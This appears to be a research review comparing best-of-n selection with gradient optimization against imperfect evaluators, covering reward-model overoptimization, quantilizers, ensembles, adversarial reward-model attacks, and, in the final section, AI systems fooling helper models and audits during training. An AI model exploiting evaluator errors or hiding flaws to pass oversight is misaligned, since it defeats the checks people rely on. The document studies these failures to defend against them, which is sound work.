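Best-of-n selection instead draws many noise samples, generates an image from each and keeps the highest-scoring one. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested this with FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator, on 200 prompts, with a budget of about 96 images per prompt. They scored each winner with the evaluators that had not chosen it, and had a Gemini model grade each image from 0 to 100.

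| Evaluator used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting for beauty slightly weakened the match to the prompt, and selecting for the match slightly reduced beauty. With every evaluator, the best of 96 images got a higher Gemini grade than a single image. The grade for the combined ranking was still rising at 64 images. On another benchmark, which tests whether objects have the right colors, shapes and textures, selecting with the aesthetic predictor lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while ImageReward raised it to 0.74. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, which matters more on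 that test.

Ma and colleagues also saw best-of-n reduce variety. In a simpler setting, they generated images of given ImageNet classes and selected among them with a classifier. As the number of candidates grew, individual images kept improving, but the set covered less of the range of real photographs. With ReNO, by contrast, images optimized from 50 different starting noises were more varied than the unoptimized ones by two measures of similarity. Loss of variety therefore depends on what a method changes and how far, not only on whether it uses a gradient.

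The ReNO paper comes closest to a direct comparison of the two methods. Eyring and colleagues used the same SD-Turbo generator to compare ReNO with ImageSelect, which generates several images and ranks them. A separate model answered questions about whether each image matched its prompt.

| Method | Color | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo alone | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| ImageSelect | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
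| ReNO | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Ranking achieved 61% to 74% of ReNO's improvement. But the paper doesn't report how many images ImageSelect ranked or which evaluator it used, so more samples might have closed the gap. The judge is also not fully independent. It builds on BLIP, a model that connects images with language, and so does ImageReward, the evaluator ReNO weights most heavily.

Other tests suggest that ReNO's gains are mostly real. When Eyring and colleagues left one of the four evaluators out of the optimization, the omitted evaluator's score still rose for 74% to 98% of images, depending on the evaluator and the generator. People preferred ReNO's images to plain SD-Turbo's 77% of the time. Optimizing for a single evaluator worked less well: following CLIPScore's gradient alone lowered the aesthetic score by 0.17, compared with a drop of 0.11 when Ma and colleagues selected by CLIPScore.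 The generators and the CLIP models differed, so these numbers can't be used to rank the methods, but they are no evidence that a short, restrained gradient search does much more damage than selection.

Ma and colleagues compared gradient steps on the noise with a local search that makes small random changes and keeps the best one. Gradient steps improved results faster at first but had no significant advantage with more computation. This was partly because each step took about three times as much computation as generating an image. The experiment did not include best-of-n.

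### Why reward guidance overshoots

*Guidance* applies the gradient during generation, pushing the noisy image toward a higher score at each denoising step. The goal is usually to sample from the exponentially tilted distribution, with weights exp(λU). Doing this exactly requires the average of exp(λU) over all the finished images that the current noisy image could become. Most software estimates this average from one or a few predicted images.

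Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, work out what this shortcut does when the base distribution is normal and the score is −‖x − a‖², which is highest at a target a. In one dimension, with a base mean of 0, a base variance of σ² and s = λσ², the results are

exact tilting: mean a·2s/(1 + 2s), variance σ²/(1 + 2s)

one predicted image: mean a·√(πs)·e^(−s)·erfi(√s), variance σ²·e^(−2s),

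where erfi is a standard function that grows slightly faster than its argument near zero and much faster later. With σ² = 1, λ = 1 and a = 3:

| Method | Mean | Variance | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilting | 2.0 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 2.2 |
| Guidance with one predicted image | 3.2 | 0.14 | −0.19 | 5.8 |

The guided samples overshoot the target and bunch together, even though the score in this example has no error. With a learned evaluator, the extra distance takes the generator further from the images on which the evaluator was accurate. Someone who chose λ to keep the divergence near 2.2 nats would get more than twice that divergence.

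Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k predicted images instead of one changes the result by at most a constant times √log k, so adding images helps very slowly. Their remedy reduces the weight on the reward to λ/(1 + 2λv), where v is the remaining variance of the finished image given the current noisy one. In the example, the weight starts at a third of λ and rises to λ as v falls to zero. The remedy gives the exact answer for normal distributions that vary equally in all directions, and it requires no extra computation.

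They also show a problem that best-of-n can solve but guidance can't. Suppose the base distribution has two equally likely clusters, and the score is 0 everywhere in the good one and −R everywhere in the bad one. The score's slope is zero almost everywhere, so guidance leaves half the samples in the bad cluster however large R is. With best-of-n, the chance of a good sample is 1 − 2^(−n), or 97% for n = 5.

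Both problems appeared with FLUX.1-dev. Under ordinary guidance by ImageReward, a picture of an archaeologist brushing talismans had no visible brush, and a scene meant to show a miner above and below ground lost its split view. The reduced weight restored both. For a diner with a neon sign meant to read "ECLIPSE", the reduced weight improved the score only slightly, while best-of-n improved it substantially. The starting noise largely determines whether the sign can be right, and the gradient can't easily change one layout into another.

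### Designs from a fixed dataset

Engineers who design molecules, proteins or materials often have a fixed set of tested designs and can run few new tests, so they fit a predictor to the existing results and use it as the evaluator. According to *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024), the usual method is to follow the predictor's gradient from known designs to new ones. The sampling alternative is to train a generator on the known designs, draw many candidates from it and rank them with the predictor.

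Design-Bench, the standard collection of benchmarks for this problem, gives methods only the poorer known designs and tests whether they can find better ones, so it is hard to do well while staying near the data. A generator fitted to poor designs rarely proposes an excellent one, which puts ranking its samples at a disadvantage. Gradient ascent can reach designs far from the data, but the predictor is least reliable on those designs.

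*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) measured this loss of reliability on the Branin function, a standard two-dimensional test problem. It trained predictors on the worst 60% of the points and checked how often they ranked a mediocre design above a nearly optimal one. The ranking error increased with distance from the training data for all three training methods tested, including two meant to improve rankings. Generating candidates and ranking them is therefore also unsafe if the generator proposes designs far from the data.

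A one-dimensional example shows how gradient ascent fails. Suppose a design is a number x with true value V = x − x²/4, which peaks at 1 when x = 2, and the tested designs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight-line predictor has a slope of 0.75 and an error of at most 0.042 on that range. Picking the highest-scoring design in the range gives x = 1, with a true value of 0.75. Gradient ascent from there with step size η = 0.1 reaches a true value of almost exactly 1 after 13 steps. After 50 steps it reaches x = 4.75, where the predictor gives 3.6 but the true value is −0.89.

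Conservative Objective Models, a method from 2021, corrects the predictor at the places that the search will reach. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, describes the procedure. During training, the method runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current predictor and uses the resulting designs to regularize it. The final search uses a similar number of steps. The added loss has the same form as SQAM's value penalty:

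α·(average score after ascent − average score of tested designs).

In the example, α = 0.05 reduces the slope from 0.75 to 0.24. The same 50 steps then end at x = 2.2, where the true value is 0.99. With α = 0.01, they end at x = 3.8, where the true value is 0.22. With α = 0.5, the slope becomes slightly negative and the search moves back into the data. The right strength depends on the true values outside the data, which the engineer doesn't have. As long as the slope stays positive, the correction doesn't change which of the tested designs ranks highest, so it matters much more for gradient ascent than for ranking.

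Other methods restrain the search itself. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* describes two: ARCOO uses a second trained model to control the step size, and DEMO runs gradient ascent, then edits the resulting designs with a diffusion model to make them more plausible. According to the review, a policy trained to choose the step size can also exploit the predictor's errors, since it learns from the same predictor.

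### Planning in a learned world model

A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. To plan, a robot's software runs a candidate sequence of actions through the model and scores it by how close the predicted final state is to the goal. A gradient planner backpropagates the distance to the goal through every predicted step and adjusts all the actions together.

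Small errors in the model's slopes can multiply over successive steps. If its estimate of how strongly each state depends on the previous one is 5% too high, then after 25 steps its estimate of the first action's effect on the final state is 3.4 times the true value.

The usual sampling planner is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). It draws a few hundred action sequences from a normal distribution, runs each through the world model and keeps the best ones. It then fits a new normal distribution to those sequences and repeats the process. Each round resembles best-of-n that keeps several samples instead of one, but the rounds build on one another as gradient steps do.

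How far CEM can move from its starting point depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose a plan is a single number, the score rises steadily with it, and CEM keeps the top 10% of plans in each round. The survivors' average is 1.75 standard deviations above the old average, and their standard deviation is 41% of the old one. Each round therefore moves the average 41% as far as the round before, so CEM stops about 3.0 of the original standard deviations from where it began, however many rounds it runs.

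Now suppose the plan has 50 numbers that all affect the score equally, and CEM fits a separate spread to each, as planning software commonly does. Selection then narrows each spread by less than 1% per round, so CEM keeps moving. With large samples, ten rounds move it about 17 standard deviations along the score's gradient, compared with about 3.5 for a single best-of-3,000 selection. CEM can therefore leave the base distribution, as repeated rounds of best-of-n can.

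Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared the two kinds of planner on the same world model and recorded both predicted and true outcomes. After each round of planning, they ran the current plan in a simulator and computed

gap = true distance from the goal − predicted distance from the goal.

A positive gap means the model overrates the plan. On 50 new maze problems, the gradient planner steadily reduced the predicted distance but failed to reduce the true one, so its gap grew. CEM's gap stayed near zero. This is unusually direct evidence that a gradient search found errors that a sampling search on the same evaluator did not. However, the comparison followed each planner over its own run rather than at equal predicted distance, so some of the difference could come from how far each one optimized.

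The gradient planner also succeeded less often, although the difference was small on one task. The table gives success rates in percent, including those for two ways of retraining the world model.

| Task | CEM | Gradient | Gradient, after training on its own plans | Gradient, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 92 | 68 | 88 | 98 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 92 | 76 | 76 | 92 |
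| Passing through a gap in a wall | 82 | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Reaching with an arm | 66 | 42 | not tested | 76 |

In these tests, the robot carried out only the first part of each plan, observed the result and planned again. Replanning this often limits the damage from any single bad plan.

### Training that closes the gap

Agrawal and colleagues trained on the unfamiliar states that the gradient planner's plans led to, by running its actions in the simulator and adding the true results to the training data. This helped in the maze but had no effect on the other two tasks, and the gap did not shrink. These results suggest that unfamiliar states were not the only reason the planner failed.

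Their more successful method applies adversarial training to the world model and needs no simulator. It alters the recorded states and actions slightly with the fast gradient sign method, then trains the model to predict the original next state anyway:

minimize over weights, maximize over small δ and δ′: ‖f(z + δ, a + δ′) − z_next‖²,

where f is the world model, z the current state, a the action and z_next the recorded next state.

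The target is not strictly correct, because a slightly different action usually leads to a slightly different state. But it makes the model less sensitive to small changes, which removes many of the steep slopes and false low points in the predicted distance. Agrawal and colleagues found that the surface became smoother and the gap shrank, while training on the planner's own plans left the surface almost as rough as before. They also found that making the changes too large could hurt performance, possibly because the model then also ignored real differences between actions.

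Agrawal and colleagues' results support the claim that a gradient planner benefits from training that acts directly on the slopes, since accurate values do not guarantee accurate slopes. The researchers also conclude that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient planning work. Three tasks are too few to establish this broader claim, particularly since more data raised success in the maze by 20 percentage points.

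The gradient planner's advantage is speed. After adversarial training, it matched or beat CEM on most tasks in about a tenth of the time. On the block-pushing task, a gradient search took from seconds to a couple of minutes, while CEM took from a few minutes to over half an hour.

Sampling also becomes harder as plans get longer. In a test on recordings of real people, the planner had to find movements that would bring a body into a target pose. Each action had 48 numbers, so a plan of 16 actions had 768. On the longest plans, CEM ended further from the target pose than the gradient planner, even when the gradient planner used the original world model. With so many numbers to choose, failing to find a good plan can hurt the result more than exploiting the model's errors.

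## Limits that hold each method back

Developers who cannot make an evaluator accurate everywhere can still restrict how an optimizer uses it. The obvious way to restrict best-of-n is to keep n small, because selection multiplies the probability of any flaw by at most n. People who use gradient ascent instead restrict the number of steps, the distance from the starting point or the evaluator's slopes, but none of these gives the same guarantee.

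### Fewer draws and softer selection

A developer who can measure true value on some prompts can raise n until the true value stops improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this point the hacking threshold. In its theory, true value can change in four ways as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because true value changes direction at most once, a simple search can find the best n. A threshold measured on easy prompts may still be too high for hard ones, where the evaluator is less accurate.

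*Soft best-of-n*, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(U/β). If β is very small, this is ordinary best-of-n. If β is very large, every draw is equally likely to win, which amounts to sampling the base model once. With β fixed, the result approaches exponential tilting as n grows. For scores between 0 and 1,

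KL(tilted ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ sinh²(1/(2β))/n.

At β = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is 0.014 nats, so the two distributions are nearly the same. At β = 0.1 with the same n, the bound is 55 nats, which is too large to guarantee anything, and n has to reach about 100,000 before it falls below 0.06 nats.

Softer selection helps when the evaluator moderately overrates a flaw. Suppose that one base answer in a thousand contains a fake citation and scores 1, while all the others score 0.5. With β = 0.1, an answer with a fake citation gets e⁵, or 148, times the weight of an ordinary one. Soft best-of-1,000 returns an answer with a fake citation 12% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary best-of-1,000, and the rate stays below 13% however many answers the model writes. But softer selection also weakens the preference for good answers, since one that scores 0.6 is only 2.7 times as likely to be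 chosen as one that scores 0.5.

Unlike best-of-n, soft best-of-n depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. If the reward model gave answers with fake citations a score of 3, their weight would be about 72 billion times that of an ordinary answer, and soft selection would return them as often as hard selection does. The factor-n bound would still hold, because the answer has to come from the n draws.

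*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of soft best-of-n with an imperfect evaluator and tests the method with several reward models. Smoothing reduced overoptimization, especially when the reward model was poor. As selection goes from soft to hard, the measure of evaluator error in the theory changes from the mean squared error on samples from the base model to the largest squared error on any answer.

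### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed an older form of softened selection at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A *q-quantilizer* ranks the base distribution by proxy score and returns a random candidate from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, samples from the top 10%. No candidate becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any harm c(x) that is never negative,

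E[c] under the quantilizer = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (p(x)/q)·c(x) = (1/q)·E[c] under the base distribution.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, states that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of relying on the base distribution. If one in a million answers from the base distribution is catastrophic, at most one in 10,000 answers from a 0.01-quantilizer will be catastrophic.

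The same inequality holds for best-of-n with n in place of 1/q, but the quantilizer achieves a higher average score under the same bound. With normally distributed scores, the average winner of best-of-10 is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.75. Both can make a flawed answer up to ten times as likely. Best-of-10 applies the full factor only to the very top answers, whereas the quantilizer applies it to the whole top tenth. Taylor proved that no other method with the same cap on probability ratios achieves a higher average score.

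Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee under the assumptions that the evaluator never underrates a candidate and overrates base samples by k on average. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. With k = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.2.

The quantilizer loses its guarantee if the evaluator can underrate some candidates without limit. Large underestimates could cancel large overestimates in the average over base samples, and the quantilizer would select mostly the overrated candidates. Carey proves that in that case, only imitating the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

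Carey also tested quantilizers on three control problems with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained with PPO learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations had a higher true score than the reward-maximizing agent in all three problems. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two problems. The theorem did not strictly apply to the networks, because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly.

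MIRI also mentions the problem that the factors multiply from one decision to the next, as they do in best-of-N sampling of robot actions. Applying the quantilizer once to complete sequences avoids this, but the base distribution must then contain good complete sequences.

### Probability ratios and distances

These guarantees concern probability ratios, so they do not cover a method that always returns one exact action. Carey points out that such methods include agents that maximize a weighted sum of reward and an imitation term. If actions are continuous, the base distribution gives any single action a probability of zero, so the ratio is infinite and the possible loss has no limit.

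A KL penalty also restrains probability ratios, but only on average, so it lacks the protection against rare flaws that the factor-n bound gives.

Wahi gives a bound on what a KL limit does achieve. If evaluator errors always lie within a range of width M, a policy at divergence K changes the average error by at most

M·√(K/2).

If errors lie between −1 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats lets the average error rise by at most 0.2. At 2 nats, which best-of-19 reaches, the bound is 2, the largest rise possible, so it rules nothing out. The bound holds for any optimization method, as long as someone controls the divergence of the outputs. Limiting the length of a prompt edit does not control divergence, because a single added line can change a model's behavior completely.

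A distance limit instead keeps each candidate within a certain distance of its starting point, whatever the base probability of the result. In the two-direction example from the equal-score comparison, base candidates have a standard deviation of 1 in direction a and 0.1 in direction b. Shifting a normal distribution by δ in a direction with standard deviation s produces a divergence of δ²/(2s²), so a shift of 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.045 nats along a and 4.5 nats along b. A distance penalty is the same for both shifts, although the shift along b moves the average candidate three standard deviations from the data.

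Adversarial examples exploit this gap, and capping the number of steps doesn't close it either. Measuring distance in standard deviations fixes the problem in the two-direction example, but nobody has an accurate equivalent for photographs or text.

Distance limits prevent some failures that KL limits allow. If a robot arm's speed must stay within 5% of a demonstrated speed, the arm never swings at triple speed. A policy with a small KL divergence from the base policy can still swing that fast in one attempt out of a hundred, if the base policy had some tiny chance of doing so. A distance limit therefore suits gradient methods when every point near the start is safe, but it protects poorly when harmful candidates lie close to good ones.

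Neither kind of limit helps when the evaluator misjudges outputs that the base model often produces. Wahi constructs an example with five possible outputs in which the base model gives a worthless output half the time and the evaluator scores it highest. The average true value of a base sample is 0.31, and best-of-2 lowers it to 0.18 with a divergence of at most 0.19 nats. Whether a policy moves toward the evaluator's mistakes matters more than how far it moves. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy that moves 0.28 nats from the base reduces the average error, while one that moves 0.013 nats increases it, because only the second policy shifts probability toward the overrated output.

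### Ensembles of evaluators

Developers can instead train an ensemble of evaluators and distrust candidates on which its members disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with both best-of-n and PPO. It followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models with the same pretraining and data but different random seeds.

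One study compared three ways to combine the scores of five learned evaluators: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the evaluators give an answer with a fake citation scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, and all give a sound answer 1.5. The fake citation ranks higher by the mean, 1.64 to 1.5. But its lowest score is 0.9 and its mean minus half the variance is 0.94, so both conservative rules favor the sound answer. Using the lowest score is safe as long as at least one evaluator does not overrate the answer.

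Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using best-of-n with n up to 12,500. The ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy, and by up to about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. The conservative rules for combining the ensemble's scores showed no overoptimization in either case, but taking the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

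Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n. The conservative rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold score. Best-of-n reached only 8.4 nats in these tests, whereas some PPO runs passed 150, so the difference between the methods may come partly from how far each one optimized. The benefit of the small penalty differs from the result of Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty did no more than early stopping.

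In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained reward models on human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. For the 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

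Reward models that shared their pretraining also shared more of their errors. When one selected an answer, others with the same pretraining also overrated it, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. So ensembles with varied pretraining worked better than ensembles with varied fine-tuning under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and both kinds beat single reward models.

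All five reward models shared some errors, which they had learned from the same data. Policies trained with them for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

A simple model shows why such errors survive. Let each evaluator's error be S + D, where S is the same for all members and D is independent for each. The average of m evaluators has an error variance of

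σ_S² + σ_D²/m.

If true values have a variance of 1, the error shared by all evaluators has σ_S = 0.3, the error specific to each has σ_D = 0.4, and everything is normally distributed, then 80% of the score gained by selecting with one evaluator is a gain in true value. The share rises to 89% with five evaluators and 92% with infinitely many. The remaining 8% comes from the shared error, S. Penalizing disagreement does not reduce it, because evaluators that all overrate an answer by the same amount do not disagree any more as a result.

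Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that attach several output layers to one network, train only small add-on modules for each member, or average the weights of several reward models into one. These save computation by sharing a pretrained model, but according to the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, many of the errors that ensemble members share come from that model.

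### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the base model to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward model's score and pick the answer with the highest result. Yu and colleagues consider the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues too conservative, because it restrains unusual answers whether or not the evaluator is wrong about them.

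A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 answers per question. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy in percent at n = 512, with the best accuracy at any n in brackets.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 81.1 (82.6) | 80.3 (81.3) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.9 (13.6) |
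| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 11.0 (18.5) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and beat the best setting of n without it. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. The reward model must have been close to useless there, so those results show little about how well the penalty corrects a decent evaluator.

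Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th. A network trained on typical answers will detect a missing final line but may not detect a subtle mistake in an answer with an ordinary style.

Larger networks roughly halved the prediction error but made selection slightly worse, with an accuracy of 78% to 80% compared with 81% to 82% for the small ones, because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. The penalty is therefore also a learned score with errors. Best-of-n can reach only the errors that occur among its samples, while an optimizer that followed the combined score's gradient could move toward answers that both networks score wrongly.

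### Retraining on what the optimizer found

The restraints so far leave the evaluator as it is during optimization. Developers can also stop partway, collect new labels on the policy's current answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), to estimate the benefit. Here R is the gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence. If developers divide the total distance d into k equal rounds, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding the k rounds gives

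R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k. With the illustrative values used earlier, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, a single round peaks at d = 7.4 with a gold score of 1.48. Four rounds over the same distance would reach 3.53.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Adding the distances is reasonable for PPO, whose KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. In exact repeated best-of-n, the divergences themselves roughly add up instead, so the formula does not apply.

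It also cannot hold for large k, because the height of the peak is proportional to k, so quality would grow without limit as rounds were added. Very short rounds depend on the formula near d = 0, where Gao and colleagues think it is wrong. Since the α term does not change, retraining in this model reduces only the errors that grow with distance and leaves the ordinary winner's curse in place.

Waiting for an ordinary training run to reveal a reward model's errors is slow. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to find them. The policy's reward is the target reward model's score minus about ten times a second reward model's score, provided that the target scores the answer above the base policy's average for that prompt. The policy thus learns to write answers that get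 a high score from the target and a very low score from the other model.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare each attack's answer with an ordinary one. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored its answer higher but people preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they also trained a policy on the target reward model's score for three times the optimal time.

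| Target | Success of the overtrained policy | Success of Adv-RM | What the target rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | Answers without punctuation |

Long training on the evaluator's score alone mostly produced decent answers with quirks such as too much formatting. Some much worse answers also scored highly, but the ordinary policy rarely produced them. Reinforcement learning can find them without the evaluator's gradient if its reward favors disagreement.

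Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. In their synthetic test, the best gold score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the score started to fall later. The procedure took three times as much computation as standard training, and adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacks resembled one another.

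In the experiments, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among attacks. A penalty on disagreement therefore adds mostly noise near the base distribution and becomes useful far from it. Adv-RM shares the main weakness of ensembles, since it cannot find an answer that both reward models overrate.

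SQAM's value penalty does a similar repair continuously, by lowering the critic's score for actions that the current policy favors.

### Whether a repair protects against other methods

Training on random noise gave the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues little protection against a gradient attack. The two-direction example suggests why, and suggests that training on the endpoints of gradient ascent should protect better against selection. In that example, the evaluator has the wrong slope for b. In linear regression, a labeled candidate provides information about this slope in proportion to b², which averages 0.01 for an ordinary candidate and about 0.016 for a best-of-300 winner, but is 0.81 at the endpoint of gradient ascent. One label on that endpoint therefore provides about as much information as 50 labels on selection's winners. Once the slope is corrected, selection also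 stops gaining from the error.

A neural network can learn to reject the strange candidates that a gradient finds without changing its scores on ordinary ones. This happened in part when Nguyen and colleagues retrained an ImageNet classifier on fooling images and it learned to recognize the images' drawing style. An evaluator retrained only on such candidates could keep a bias toward long answers, which best-of-n would still exploit.

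Labeling the answers that best-of-n selects would correct that bias more directly. These labels would also help against reinforcement learning early in training, when the policy's answers still resemble the base model's, but they would help less as the policy moves away from the base model.

Adv-RM provides some evidence that training a reward model on attacks can protect it against errors other than those the attacks found. Ordinary training rarely produced these attacks, yet reward models trained on them withstood ordinary training for longer. However, both the attacker and the later policies were trained with policy gradients that used only reward scores, and Bukharin and colleagues did not test the repaired reward models against best-of-n or input gradients. The weak transfer of attacks between reward models offers only limited reassurance, because the attacker was rewarded for answers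 that a second model scored low and so avoided errors the two models shared.

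## What the difference means for training advanced AI on proxies

Garrabrant used the example of designing a rocket to explain his worry about AI systems that model human approval. In one procedure, an AI system optimizes designs against written specifications, and a person reviews the results one by one until a design seems good. In the other, the system also has an accurate model of the person, and it optimizes for the specifications and the modeled approval together before the person looks. Garrabrant trusted the second procedure less because he suspected that approval is a good guide to value among sampled designs, even very many of them, but a poor guide among designs that a local search has already adjusted to win approval.

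He wanted to save human approval as a test set, the data that engineers hold back from training to check the result. Suppose that, of the designs that meet the specifications, 10% work and look sound, 0.1% look sound but hide a fatal flaw, and the rest look bad. If the search doesn't use the approval model, the person accepts 10.1% of the designs, and about 1% of those hide a flaw. If the search does use it, nearly every design looks sound, so the person accepts nearly all of them. If half of those look sound only because the search hid a flaw, half of the accepted rockets fail. The person's check then provides almost no information, because the search has already removed nearly every design they would have rejected.

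Garrabrant also noted that his intuition could be wrong because he might be underestimating how many designs the person would have to look at. Suppose that only one design in a million works and looks sound, while ten in a million look sound but hide a flaw. The person then has to view about 91,000 designs on average to find one that looks sound, and 91% of the designs they accept are flawed, even though nobody used a gradient or a model of approval. Even if deceptive designs are rare, sampling is safe here only if they are rarer than good ones.

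One reply to Garrabrant was that the safer procedure benefits from having two different proxies. The specifications and the person make different mistakes, so a design that passes both is more likely to work than one that passes only one. If designs are optimized for predicted approval, the person's approval is no longer an independent check. The same would happen if developers sampled a huge number of designs and kept those the approval model scored highest. On this view, developers should keep at least one evaluator out of the optimization, whichever method they use. The image classifier experiments partly support this, since classifiers that the search had not targeted caught some of the errors it found, though they shared many others.

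### Whether fresh human feedback is enough

Most plans for aligning advanced AI use a helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check the main one. Some alignment researchers subjectively rate the risk of these plans by how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how strongly training rewards it for doing so. They consider reinforcement learning on a reward model high risk, because fooling the helper raises the score that training maximizes. They say the same of debate and similar schemes, in which AI systems help people judge work too hard to judge alone. They rate imitating human demonstrations as low to medium risk, but it limits the main system to roughly human ability.

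Tools that only audit a finished system also get a low to medium rating, because developers don't train on their results. But a developer who has spent a lot of money on a system that fails its audit will probably adjust the training and try again. Releasing the first of several systems to pass is a form of selection, and it favors systems that fool the audit as well as systems that deserve to pass.

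These researchers doubt that greater ability will make helpers robust. In 2022, a team trained an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games. A later version still won 76% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. An optimizer can therefore find errors in a system that is much better than it at the task.

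An optimist could reply that in ordinary training on human feedback, the reward model only has to be right about answers that the policy gives now or will give soon, as long as people keep labeling the policy's current answers and developers keep updating the reward model. A less robust reward model then needs more labels, but larger models have tended to need fewer. A KL penalty also helps by slowing the policy's movement away from answers that people have already judged.

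How often people label new answers affects whether they catch an exploit before it spreads. Suppose that an exploit appears in one answer in a million, and that each training batch makes it 20% more common. It appears in about 0.15% of answers after 40 batches and in every answer by batch 76. If people label 1,000 new answers every ten batches, they have a 77% chance of seeing the exploit at batch 40 and will almost certainly have seen it by batch 50. If they label only every hundred batches, they see it after it has already spread to every answer.

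The pessimists answer that the number of labels could grow exponentially if every exploit needs its own correction. They add that teaching a system to outperform people may take so many training steps that human labeling cannot keep up. Once training has rewarded a bad behavior, they argue, later corrections might remove it or might teach the system to hide it better. The optimists respond that exploiting a reward model's errors mostly produces a worse product, that this happens early, in weak systems, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix it. They agree that the people giving feedback must not be fooled.

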